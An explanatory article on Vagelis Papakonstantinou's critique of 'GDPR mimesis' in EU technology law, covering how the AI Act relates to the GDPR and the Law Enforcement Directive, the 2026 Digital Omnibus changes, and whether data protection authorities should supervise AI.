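# Vagelis Papakonstantinou on the AI Act and EU data protection law

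## Who is Vagelis Papakonstantinou, and which laws does he write about?

Vagelis Papakonstantinou is Professor of Personal Data Protection Law at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). He writes about how the European Union regulates digital technology, including, since 2020, artificial intelligence. He and Paul De Hert, a law professor at the same university, use the phrase "GDPR mimesis" for the EU's copying of its general data protection law into its other technology laws. He has also written about police use of AI to identify people by their faces or other bodily features.

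Three EU laws recur in Papakonstantinou's work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 covers the processing of personal data in general. Directive 2016/680, the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), covers the processing of personal data by police and criminal justice authorities. Regulation 2024/1689, the AI Act, covers AI systems and models, whether or not they process personal data.

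### Career

According to his official biography, the Cyber and Data Security Lab's *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*, he directs that lab at VUB and has taken part in legislative and expert committees on data protection law since the early 2000s. The laws listed include the GDPR, the LED, the 2008 Framework Decision that preceded the LED, the EU directive on airline passenger records, the Council of Europe's revised data protection convention, and Law 4624/2019, the Greek statute that accompanies the GDPR and puts the LED into national law. The biography does not describe his part in each text or show that he drafted any particular article.

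From 2016 to 2021 he was an alternate member of the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, the independent data protection authority (DPA) that enforces data protection law in Greece. His research group's profile from those years, VUB-LSTS's *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*, describes his research as emphasizing supervision, particularly how DPAs cooperate across the world.

He also practises business and technology law through MPlegal, a firm in Athens and Brussels that focuses on start-ups and mid-sized companies. From 2021 to 2024 he was data protection officer of the Greek political party Nea Demokratia, a compliance adviser role that the GDPR requires some organisations to fill. He has taken part in more than two dozen EU-funded research projects. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's research portal, his current projects include PopEye, on biometric identification of passengers at the EU's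 external borders, and SALUS, on forensic tools for law enforcement.

### The GDPR

The GDPR applies when someone processes personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Processing means nearly anything one can do with data, such as collecting, storing, consulting, sharing or deleting it. Docquir and Cornette (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, explain that the law covers automated processing, and manual processing where the data belong to a filing system. It binds organisations with an establishment in the EU (the establishment test) and organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there (the targeting test).

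The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer. The data subject is the person the data are about. Most duties fall on the controller, who needs one of six legal grounds (consent is one), may not collect more data than the purpose requires, and must be able to demonstrate compliance. Data subjects can demand a copy of their data, the correction of errors and, in some cases, erasure. They also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Data protection authorities investigate complaints and can fine a controller or order it to stop processing data.

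In a 2021 European Law Blog post, *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, Papakonstantinou and De Hert traced this arrangement of roles, principles, rights and specialised authorities to a 1970 act of the German state of Hesse. Sweden, France and Germany followed in the same decade, and a 1995 directive extended it to the whole EU. In their account, the GDPR expanded that system and adapted it to the internet rather than replacing it.

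The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights grants it to everyone. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) repeats the right and gives the EU the power to legislate on it. A controller therefore needs a legal ground even for processing that harms nobody.

### Why police have a separate law

The LED applies when a competent authority, such as a police force or a public prosecutor, processes personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. Because the purpose matters as much as the organisation, the LED covers a police force's burglary file but not its payroll, which falls under the GDPR.

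When EU governments signed the Lisbon Treaty in 2007, they attached a declaration that policing and criminal justice might need specific data protection rules because of the nature of the field. A suspect will not consent to surveillance, and the police cannot announce it beforehand. The legal ground for processing under the LED is therefore a task that the law assigns to the authority. Where necessary and proportionate, national law may delay or restrict what the police tell people about their data and restrict their access to it. Anyone refused access can ask the DPA to check the processing instead.

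The LED is stricter than the GDPR in some respects. Police must, as far as possible, distinguish in their records between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses. They may process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and the law provides safeguards.

The GDPR applies directly in every member state because it is a regulation. The LED is a directive, which sets results that each state has to achieve through its own legislation, so the exact powers of the police over data depend on national law.

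### The AI Act

The AI Act takes its method from EU product safety law, which covers goods such as machinery, toys and medical devices. A manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements, documents the result and puts the CE mark on it before selling it. National authorities then inspect products on the market. In the AI Act, the provider takes the manufacturer's role by developing an AI system and putting it on the market or into service. The deployer, for instance a bank, a hospital or a police force, uses the system under their own authority. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, reproduces the scope clause, which applies the Act to providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are based.

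The AI Act bases duties on risk. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases and, outside a few listed cases, live remote biometric identification by police in public places. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing features such as faces with a database. The Act allows high-risk systems only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or because its use appears in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Some other systems, including chatbots and deepfake generators, have disclosure duties. Most remaining AI systems have almost no duties. The Act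 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in a separate chapter.

A company that buys software to rank job applicants has duties under both the AI Act and the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The company is the deployer, so it must follow the instructions for use and put a competent person in charge of oversight. Under the GDPR, the company is also a controller. It needs a legal ground for processing the applications, and it must tell applicants what it does with their data and respond when they ask for a copy. Meeting the requirements of one law doesn't guarantee compliance with the other, so the company could still process applicants' data unlawfully with a tool that has a CE mark. Docquir and Cornette treat the two laws as complementary and advise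 that many AI systems must comply with both.

The laws differ more in method than in aim, since the AI Act also names the protection of fundamental rights among its purposes. But it gives individuals far fewer rights they can use themselves. They can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act. For most kinds of Annex III system, they can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that is based on its output and significantly affects them. The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's general rights of access, correction and erasure.

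Its treaty bases reflect this mixture. Article 114 TFEU, the usual basis for product rules, allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 16 covers data protection. The Act's third recital confines Article 16 to the restrictions on law enforcement's use of AI for remote biometric identification, for sorting people into categories by biometric data, and for assessing the risk that an individual will offend. Most of the Act is therefore market law, and a small but contested part is data protection law for the police. Denmark and Ireland have treaty opt-outs in criminal justice and policing, so those restrictions do not bind them where the opt-outs apply.

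### His writings on AI, 2021 to 2026

Papakonstantinou's views on the AI Act need to be read with their dates in mind, because the text changed over almost four years. In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a regulation on ethical principles for AI. The Commission published its own, quite different proposal in April 2021. Parliament and the member states negotiated over it through 2023 and adopted the Act in June 2024. The Commission's proposal used the term "user" for what the adopted Act calls a "deployer".

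- 26 February 2021: DataTech's *EU forsøger at gentage GDPR-modellen for AI* (2021), a Danish interview. The headline gives his view that the EU was trying to repeat the GDPR model for AI and that this would not work. The Commission had not yet made its proposal.
- 1 April 2021, with De Hert: the European Law Blog post on GDPR mimesis. On AI, it addresses Parliament's 2020 resolution.
- 8 July 2021, with De Hert: *EU Lawmaking in the Artificial Intelligent Age*, a second post on the same blog, which followed the Commission's proposal.
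- 21 May 2022, with De Hert: *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, an article in the journal *Technology and Regulation* and the long version of the argument. It addresses the Commission's 2021 proposal.
- 2023: an article in the criminal law journal *eucrim* on police use of biometric identification, from the period of the negotiations.
- 2024, with De Hert: a book that develops the 2022 article, published in the year of the Act's adoption.
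- 19 June 2025, with A. N. Vidaki: *Democratic legitimacy of AI in judicial decision-making*, in the journal *AI & Society*. It postdates the adopted law, but its subject is AI in the courts.
- 26 January 2026, with Bouchagiar, Piemonte, Trigo Kramcsák, Papadouli, Vidaki, Papathanasopoulou, Koutsoupia, Zhu and Vlachos: *EU AI Law and Policy in 2025*, a review of the year after the Act's adoption. It is the second paper in the Cyber and Data Security Lab's *Regulation of Digital Technologies Research Paper Series*, which the lab runs on the preprint server SSRN.

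The best-documented arguments in this list are thus about drafts. According to the VUB portal, Papakonstantinou gave a talk in March 2025, after the Act became law, on "act-ification", GDPR mimesis and "EU law brutality", the three phenomena of the 2022 article. But the lab's list of its 2025 publications, in *2025: A Year in Review*, contains no work by him on how the adopted AI Act and the GDPR fit together. A review with ten authors is also weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. His latest book, *Archipelago, and the information platform that is the state* (March 2026), is a work of political philosophy.

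### The Digital Omnibus and the dates that now apply

On 19 November 2025, after those drafts, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of further amendments to EU digital laws. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the package's changes to the AI Act and to data protection law are separate proposals and have had different outcomes.

Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Its main effect is delay. According to the recitals, technical standards for high-risk systems and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators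 had expected.

The dates below combine the original timetable with the new dates. MHC's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* (2026) describes the first two stages of the original timetable. The new dates come from *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and from Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

| Date | What applies from then |
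|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and the duty on AI literacy of staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
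| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III, including law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The police are therefore already banned from most live biometric identification, but the requirements for their high-risk systems will not apply for another year.

The amending regulation also expands who may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems do so, exceptionally and under strict safeguards. The permission now extends to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The recitals tie it to the conditions that the GDPR and the LED already set for sensitive data.

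The GDPR part is still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council wants to make AI training easier and to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data, which determines what the law covers. The Council will next negotiate with Parliament, and the GDPR's existing rules remain in force until the two institutions adopt a text.

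## Does the AI Act copy the GDPR, and which law governs AI that uses personal data?

Papakonstantinou and De Hert first noted the resemblance to the GDPR in a November 2020 blog post about the European Parliament's plans for AI. In an April 2021 European Law Blog post, they developed this observation into a method of breaking the GDPR into its parts and looking for those parts in newer laws.

### The argument of April 2021

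In definitional mimesis, a law creates its own set of actors who relate to each other as the GDPR's controller, processor and data subject do. In substantive mimesis, it reuses the GDPR's principles, rights and compliance tools. In institutional mimesis, it copies the GDPR's authorities and boards, which raises the separate question of who should supervise AI.

Parliament's October 2020 resolution included the text of a possible regulation, which the two authors compared with the GDPR. Article 4 defined a "user", a "developer" and a "deployer", which they likened to the data subject, controller and processor. They thought the principles in Article 5 closely followed the GDPR's. The risk assessment in Article 14 reminded them of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis that controllers must make before high-risk processing. The compliance assessment in Article 15 reminded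 them of prior consultation, in which a controller consults the DPA because a DPIA has shown a high risk that the controller cannot reduce. They describe these tools as "akin to institutional mimesis", but the tools are procedures for companies, so they fit the substantive category better.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert's hypothesis is that EU legislators use the GDPR as a model when they want to protect people from a technology. They didn't claim this of every EU technology law, and they found "not a trace" of the GDPR's scheme in two laws the Commission proposed in December 2020: the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on the largest platforms. The DSA's drafters already had a model in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Both proposals also aimed mainly to regulate a market, whereas Parliament's AI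 text aimed to protect individuals.

They call the GDPR "immensely successful" but consider mimesis, the copying of it in other laws, "ultimately a bad thing". Their practical complaint is complexity. One company could be a controller under the GDPR, a "data holder" under the Data Governance Act (a law on data sharing, then in draft) and a "developer" under an AI law, and its lawyers would have to manage all three roles. They also worry that people who recognise GDPR-like features in a law with other aims will expect GDPR-like protection. Here they draw on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rules should be clear, free of contradictions, fairly constant and possible to obey. Finally, they object that copying lacks creativity, and that a legislator must at some point contribute something of its own.

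The appeal to creativity is weak because originality has no obvious value in a statute, and familiar wording lets companies and courts reuse what they already know. The claims about complexity and false expectations concern consequences, so they can be checked against the adopted Act.

### From the Commission's draft to the 2024 book

The Commission published its proposal three weeks after the April post. The second post, in July 2021, grouped GDPR mimesis with two other labels. "Act-ification" is the habit of giving EU laws short official names ending in "Act". "Regulatory brutality" is the imposition of whole new legal systems on member states with little regard for national law.

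The 2022 article applies the mimesis argument to the Commission's draft in detail and uses a stricter test. Papakonstantinou and De Hert now count a law as an imitation only if all three forms of mimesis appear together, because many unrelated laws define their own terms or set up an authority. They now treat the DSA as a partial case because they see the GDPR's influence in its supervisory bodies but still not in its terms or principles.

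They thought the draft AI Act met every part of the test. As evidence of definitional mimesis, they pointed to the "provider", who makes the decisions and affects passive "users" directly or through importers, distributors and authorised representatives. For substantive mimesis, they listed the exemption for personal use, declarations of conformity, codes of conduct, the register of AI systems and the duty of foreign providers to appoint an EU representative. They thought perhaps the most important item was the principle of accountability, which requires a company to demonstrate its own compliance.

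In their footnotes, they conceded that the draft resembled the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product safety laws, as the Commission had acknowledged. They replied that the template has no principle of accountability. They also conceded there that, unlike the GDPR, the draft gave users no rights.

The matching of terms is loose. In April 2021 they paired the Data Governance Act's "data holders" with data subjects and its "data users" with controllers. In 2022 they reversed this, pairing data holders with controllers and data users with data subjects. If the same term can stand for either side of the relationship, almost any law with two parties will pass the definitional test.

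According to the publisher's record, Papakonstantinou and De Hert's book came out on 19 March 2024, nearly three months before the AI Act was adopted. One of its four parts is about mimesis. The abstract describes the three phenomena as common to all EU initiatives on digital technologies. This claim is stronger than the 2022 article's "all, or most" and is hard to reconcile with the DSA's partial score.

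No known publication by Papakonstantinou applies the three-part test to the adopted text. The review of EU AI law in 2025 is an annual survey, which the Cyber and Data Security Lab issued alongside a similar survey on cybersecurity.

### What the adopted Act takes from each model

| Feature of the adopted Act | Closest match in the GDPR | Closest match in product safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, importer, distributor, authorised representative | Controller and processor, loosely; EU representative | Manufacturer, importer, distributor, authorised representative |
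| Conformity assessment, declaration of conformity, CE mark | Voluntary certification, loosely | The same instruments |
| Duty to give authorities proof of conformity | Accountability | The same duty on manufacturers |
| Public register of high-risk systems | None | Registration of medical devices |
| Reach beyond the EU | Targeting test | Rules for any product sold in the EU |
| Exemption for personal, non-professional use | Household exemption | None |
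| Fundamental rights impact assessment | DPIA | None |
| Right to an explanation | Rights concerning automated decisions | None |

Much of the 2022 article's evidence points to product law at least as strongly as to the GDPR. The chain from provider to distributor matches the one in the EU's template for product law, Decision 768/2008, with "provider" in place of "manufacturer". For accountability, the authors cited Article 23 of the draft, which required providers to give authorities all the documents necessary to demonstrate conformity. Decision 768/2008 puts that duty on manufacturers in nearly the same words. The register is also an odd example, since the GDPR abolished the general duty to notify authorities of data processing, as the authors themselves say when they discuss the Data Governance Act.

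Their reading of "user" is a more serious problem. Article 3(4) of the Commission's draft, which they cite for the personal-use exemption, defined a user as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank or an employer. The people affected by these systems, such as loan applicants and job candidates, had no defined role. A user was therefore much closer to a controller than to a data subject, and the draft lacked the relationship between controller and data subject that is central to the GDPR. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) drew on four decades of EU product safety regimes to analyse the proposal, and those regimes are a better guide to its structure.

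The Act moved closer to the GDPR after that. The draft contained neither the fundamental rights impact assessment nor the right to an explanation, which are now Articles 27 and 86. Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, traces the impact assessment to Parliament's negotiating position and to pressure from human rights groups. Her chapter on the Act appears in an anniversary book published in June 2024 by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2024), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Her account fits Papakonstantinou and De Hert's hypothesis rather well, because the GDPR-like rules arrived when people pushed for more protection of individuals. But the Act is still a product law in its structure and most of its vocabulary. The poor match in definitions is enough for it to fail Papakonstantinou and De Hert's test, which requires all three forms of mimesis.

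### Article 2(7): the GDPR still decides whether processing is lawful

When an AI system processes personal data, both laws apply. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law covers personal data processed in connection with the Act's rights and obligations, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, the Law Enforcement Directive or the related laws on EU institutions and electronic communications. The 2024 text makes two exceptions, for correcting bias and for regulatory sandboxes.

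According to recital 63, the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically states otherwise, and classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other laws. So a provider that fully complies with the Act may still have no right to use its training data, and the GDPR can prohibit a practice that the Act doesn't ban.

Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who wrote another chapter of the EDPS book, finds the wording of Article 2(7) evasive. By contrast, the DSA, the Data Governance Act and the Data Act apply "without prejudice" to data protection law, the usual formula for giving another law precedence. She also thinks it is unclear whether data processed "in connection with" the AI Act's rights and obligations covers everything an AI system processes. Recital 10 largely settles this question, because it preserves the duties of providers and deployers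 as controllers or processors whenever the design, development or use of AI involves personal data. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret unclear provisions.

### The exceptions for bias and for sandboxes

The GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, health or religion, unless an exception applies. This makes it hard to test AI for discrimination, because a developer can't check whether a tool disadvantages ethnic minorities without knowing who belongs to one. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act therefore let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers could use it only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective, and they could not share it with anyone else. Smuha thinks data protection law arguably imposed these conditions already, and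 that legislators probably repeated them to stop providers from abusing the permission.

The Digital Omnibus extended this permission in a new Article 4a. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justify the extension on the grounds that bias can also result from what deployers do, and can occur in systems outside the high-risk category. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. The conditions stay the same. Providers can rely on Article 4a before the high-risk requirements apply, which gives them time to prepare.

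The wider permission may be open to challenge. Zanfir-Fortuna cites rulings in which the EU Court of Justice treated any law providing for the processing of personal data as an interference with Article 8 of the Charter, even if nobody is disadvantaged. Such a law must set clear and precise limits. She goes too far when she calls Article 10(5) an obligation to process sensitive data, because under its wording providers "may" do so. But her underlying concern applies more strongly since the Omnibus, which extends an exception for high-risk systems to AI in general.

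In a regulatory sandbox, developers build and test AI under an authority's supervision before marketing it. Article 59 lets them reuse personal data there that was lawfully collected for another purpose, which the GDPR normally restricts. The system must serve a substantial public interest, and the developer must monitor the risks to data subjects and keep logs of the processing. Article 59 does not authorise fully automated decisions about people. The Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level. The recital on changes to the sandbox rules names Articles 57, 58 and 60 but not Article 59, which suggests that the conditions for reusing data stay the same.

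Larger changes could come through the GDPR itself. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would confirm that controllers can develop and operate AI on the basis of "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned but not to obtain consent. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, criticises the proposal for leaving the "operation" of AI undefined and letting member states bring back a consent requirement. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects controversy over the Council's position on the proposal.

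### Smuha's case that data protection law remains paramount

Papakonstantinou and De Hert think the EU copied its data protection law too readily. Smuha makes almost the opposite complaint. She calls the AI Act "first and foremost a market harmonization instrument" that treats AI systems like washing machines or fridges, although they can harm society as well as individuals. She thinks the EU could have based more of the Act on Article 16 TFEU, which lets it legislate on data protection, and given people rights instead of mainly sorting systems by risk.

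She argues that data protection law remains paramount, partly because Article 8 of the Charter is higher law, so the Court of Justice can annul any part of the AI Act that violates it. She also points to gaps in the Act. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a violation of a fundamental right requires no proof of harm. The Act also mostly prevents member states from adding stricter AI rules, so where it is too lenient, people have to fall back on data protection law.

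Smuha admits that it is less certain how much that helps them in practice. A claimant can argue in court that a high-risk system is unlawful under the GDPR even though the AI Act allows it. But judges may hesitate to forbid a system that legislators chose to regulate, and she expects the burden of proof to be very high. If a member state bans the system by statute, the provider can challenge the ban as an obstacle to the internal market.

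Her reading fits the adopted text better than the mimesis argument does, particularly on Article 2(7) and recital 63. The Omnibus has since exposed a limit of her reading. Article 2(7) protects the GDPR from the AI Act but doesn't stop legislators from amending the GDPR, so data protection law could keep its precedence and still protect people less.

### An employer buys a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a Belgian retailer receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys a tool that ranks CVs, and its recruiters read only the top 200.

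The software firm is the provider, and the retailer is both deployer and controller. If the firm hosts the tool and handles the CVs on the retailer's instructions, it is also a processor. If it uses the CVs to train its next product for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. If the retailer puts its own name on the tool or modifies it substantially, the retailer becomes a provider.

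| Task | AI Act | GDPR | Do the duties double up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before use | The firm assesses conformity and affixes the CE mark | The retailer carries out a DPIA | No; the retailer uses the firm's information in its DPIA |
| Fundamental rights assessment | Required of public employers and private providers of public services, not of this retailer | No separate assessment; the DPIA covers part of the ground | Only for those employers, who need not repeat what the DPIA covers |
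| Informing applicants | The retailer tells them that it uses a high-risk system | The retailer explains its purposes, legal ground and any automated decisions | Yes, but one notice can do both |
| Human involvement | A competent person oversees the tool | Applicants can ask for human intervention in fully automated decisions | Partly |
| Explaining a rejection | The retailer explains the tool's role | The retailer explains the logic of a fully automated decision | No; the Act's right applies only where other EU law gives none |
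| Keeping records | Logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise | Personal data for no longer than necessary | They can conflict |
| Access, correction, erasure | No general right | Rights against the retailer | No |

The explanation duty is the hardest to apply. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, the 1,800 applicants whose CVs nobody reads have a good argument that the tool's ranking was an automated decision, which would give them a right to an explanation under the GDPR. An applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading the CV and considering the ranking would rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The retailer therefore cannot tell which law applies to an applicant without knowing whether a recruiter read the CV.

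For now the GDPR provides nearly all the protection, because the AI Act's requirements for such tools don't apply until 2 December 2027. The duty to inform applicants also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. The Commission's GDPR proposal could weaken that protection. In a November 2026 item on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, Muna Turki reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would reduce employees' data protection rights.

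So Papakonstantinou and De Hert were right that companies would accumulate roles. The retailer has two and the software firm up to three, and a change in how either uses the tool or the CVs can add another. Parliament has also studied how the Act interacts with other EU digital laws (the study is listed in King & Spalding's *EU UK AI Round-up December 2025* (2025)). The duties overlap less than the roles do, because the Act coordinates several of those duties with the GDPR.

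The retailer has two sets of duties because two laws cover the same recruitment process, and this would be true even if the AI Act had borrowed nothing from the GDPR. Copying is therefore a poor explanation for the remaining complexity, and more exact copying might even have reduced it. If the Act had put the deployer's duties on the "controller", the retailer would have had one fewer role to work out, although the Act would then have needed another term for cases where AI processes no personal data.

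## Should data protection authorities supervise AI?

The Belgian retailer with the CV-ranking tool answers to a DPA under the GDPR and to a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. Member states may give both jobs to the DPA, and the DPAs have asked them to. Papakonstantinou has written about a related but different matter, the risk of copying the GDPR's institutions.

### What Papakonstantinou has written about supervision

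In their April 2021 European Law Blog post, Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrote that copying institutions ("institutional mimesis") may cause more serious problems than copying definitions or rules. They thought that copied definitions may be unavoidable in technology law and that copied rules can give people continuous protection. They worried about false expectations mainly where institutions were copied, because similar names suggest similar aims and methods.

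Their example was the European Data Innovation Board, which the Commission had proposed in its draft Data Governance Act. Its name resembles that of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national DPAs sit together and can settle disputes among themselves with binding decisions, but the Innovation Board was "no more than an expert body".

Few people probably know either board well enough to be misled. The 2022 version of the argument is stronger because it concerns national authorities, which people deal with directly. In it, Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrote that the GDPR had taught Europeans that a state agency can hear their complaints and fine offenders. A law that sets up a similar agency without similar powers would copy the GDPR "without any of the GDPR benefits". They also asked whether "state agencies' inflation" was the EU's answer to digital technology. New agencies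 can fit badly into a country's administration, with staff whose employment status is unclear and investigative powers that national law reserves for other bodies.

They counted the draft AI Act's national authorities and its European AI Board as examples of institutional mimesis. In a footnote, they wrongly argued that EU product law, unlike the draft, did not oblige its enforcement authorities to be impartial and objective. Regulation 2019/1020, the general EU law on market surveillance, already required authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, and Article 70 of the adopted AI Act repeats this wording.

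Their warning about expectations partly fits the adopted Act. The AI Board consists of one representative per member state and only advises, so it differs from the EDPB much as the Innovation Board does. But according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the national authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrective measures and impose penalties. They owe complainants less than a DPA does under the GDPR. A DPA must investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate and report the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if it doesn't. Article 85 of the AI Act only requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and to handle them under its own procedures.

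Neither the 2021 post nor the 2022 article takes a position on whether DPAs should supervise AI, and no later statement by Papakonstantinou on the question has been found. The 2024 book may discuss it. His doubts about new bodies do not imply that he wants DPAs to take the role. Having a DPA supervise AI avoids creating a new agency, but it could also lead people to expect GDPR rights from a product law, the kind of confusion he and De Hert feared.

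### Who supervises what under the AI Act

Article 70 required each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. The notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, the organisations that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A state with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. Governments can pick almost any public body, provided it is impartial and has enough money, staff and technical capacity. For some systems, however, the Act limits which authorities governments can choose or specifies the authority.

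| AI system | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Normally the authority that already inspects the product |
| High-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services | Normally the financial supervisor |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration, border control, justice and elections | The DPA, or an authority that meets the same conditions |
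| Systems that EU institutions and agencies use | The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) |
| General-purpose models, and some systems built on them | The Commission's AI Office |
| Most other systems | Whichever authority the member state chooses |

Article 74(8) sets the rule for police, migration and justice systems, and for high-risk biometric systems in those fields. A state that doesn't want its DPA in this role must choose an authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive. That authority must take no outside instructions and have its own staff and budget, and its members must have fixed terms and protection from arbitrary dismissal, so an ordinary department of an interior ministry would not qualify.

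The AI Act itself made the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the AI supervisor for EU bodies. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who holds that office, described the arrangement to members of the European Parliament in March 2026. According to his *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026), many early commentators took the choice of the EDPS as a hint to member states about their own arrangements. The EDPS is now these bodies' data protection authority, market surveillance authority and, for certain biometric and emotion recognition systems, notified body. Wiewiórowski has put the AI Act staff in a separate unit and is considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between the two supervisory roles. A voluntary survey of EU bodies found that their potentially high-risk systems were concentrated in security and justice, and in employment.

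DPAs without any of these roles still have powers under Article 77, which covers authorities that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies. They can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems under Annex III. If the documentation doesn't show whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. They also keep all their powers under the GDPR, including over AI that is not high-risk, so they can still supervise AI even if their government gives them no role in enforcing the AI Act.

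### The arguments for and against DPAs

On 16 July 2024, four days after the Act's publication, the EDPB adopted a statement on who should enforce it. The French DPA, CNIL, summarised the statement in *AI Act: Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems* (2024). According to this summary, the EDPB wanted governments to choose DPAs to supervise all systems covered by Article 74(8) and to consider them for other high-risk systems likely to affect people's rights. It also wanted the DPA to be the single point of contact.

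The EDPB's main argument was that DPAs already had experience of writing guidance on AI and taking enforcement action over it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Give data watchdogs key AI role*. Independent research by Joanna Mazur of the University of Warsaw supports this. Her *What should be the role of DPAs* examines their record on automated decisions and concludes that they are well suited to overseeing high-risk AI and that most have relevant enforcement experience. DPAs are also independent by law, which matters most when the deployer is the police or another part of the state. If DPAs supervised AI, a company whose system processes personal data would also have one authority interpreting both the AI Act and data protection law.

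However, Wiewiórowski told Parliament that the EDPB itself has no role in enforcing the AI Act. If the Greek and French DPAs disagree about a high-risk system, the EDPB can settle only the GDPR side of the dispute. The EDPB and the Commission are writing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact.

The law firm CMS argues for specialist authorities in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, on the grounds that AI is too bound up with the products and services that contain it for any single authority to supervise all of it. This is convincing for products such as insulin pumps, but the EDPB did not ask for DPAs to supervise those. It is less convincing for recruitment or welfare software, where the likely harm is discrimination or an unexplained refusal. Even there, inspectors have to test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and many DPAs would have to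 hire engineers to do this.

Resources are a more serious problem. Longinidou and a co-author warn in *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, a post for the European Institute of Public Administration, that DPAs already have a long list of tasks and too little money. They add that a double role could blur the line between the two laws. A new agency would need money too, so cost alone isn't an argument against DPAs. But a DPA has to deal with every GDPR complaint it receives, and without a separate budget its AI inspections could easily get lower priority.

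Another question is whether DPAs' existing mandate conflicts with supervising AI. A German draft law gave AI supervision to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, partly because DPAs "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights" and might hold back innovation. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that the German DPAs called this a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The government's reason is odd, since protecting fundamental rights is one of the AI Act's stated purposes. A police force's doubts about the neutrality of DPAs would be easier to understand, because the EDPB and the EDPS called in 2021 for a ban on biometric recognition in public places.

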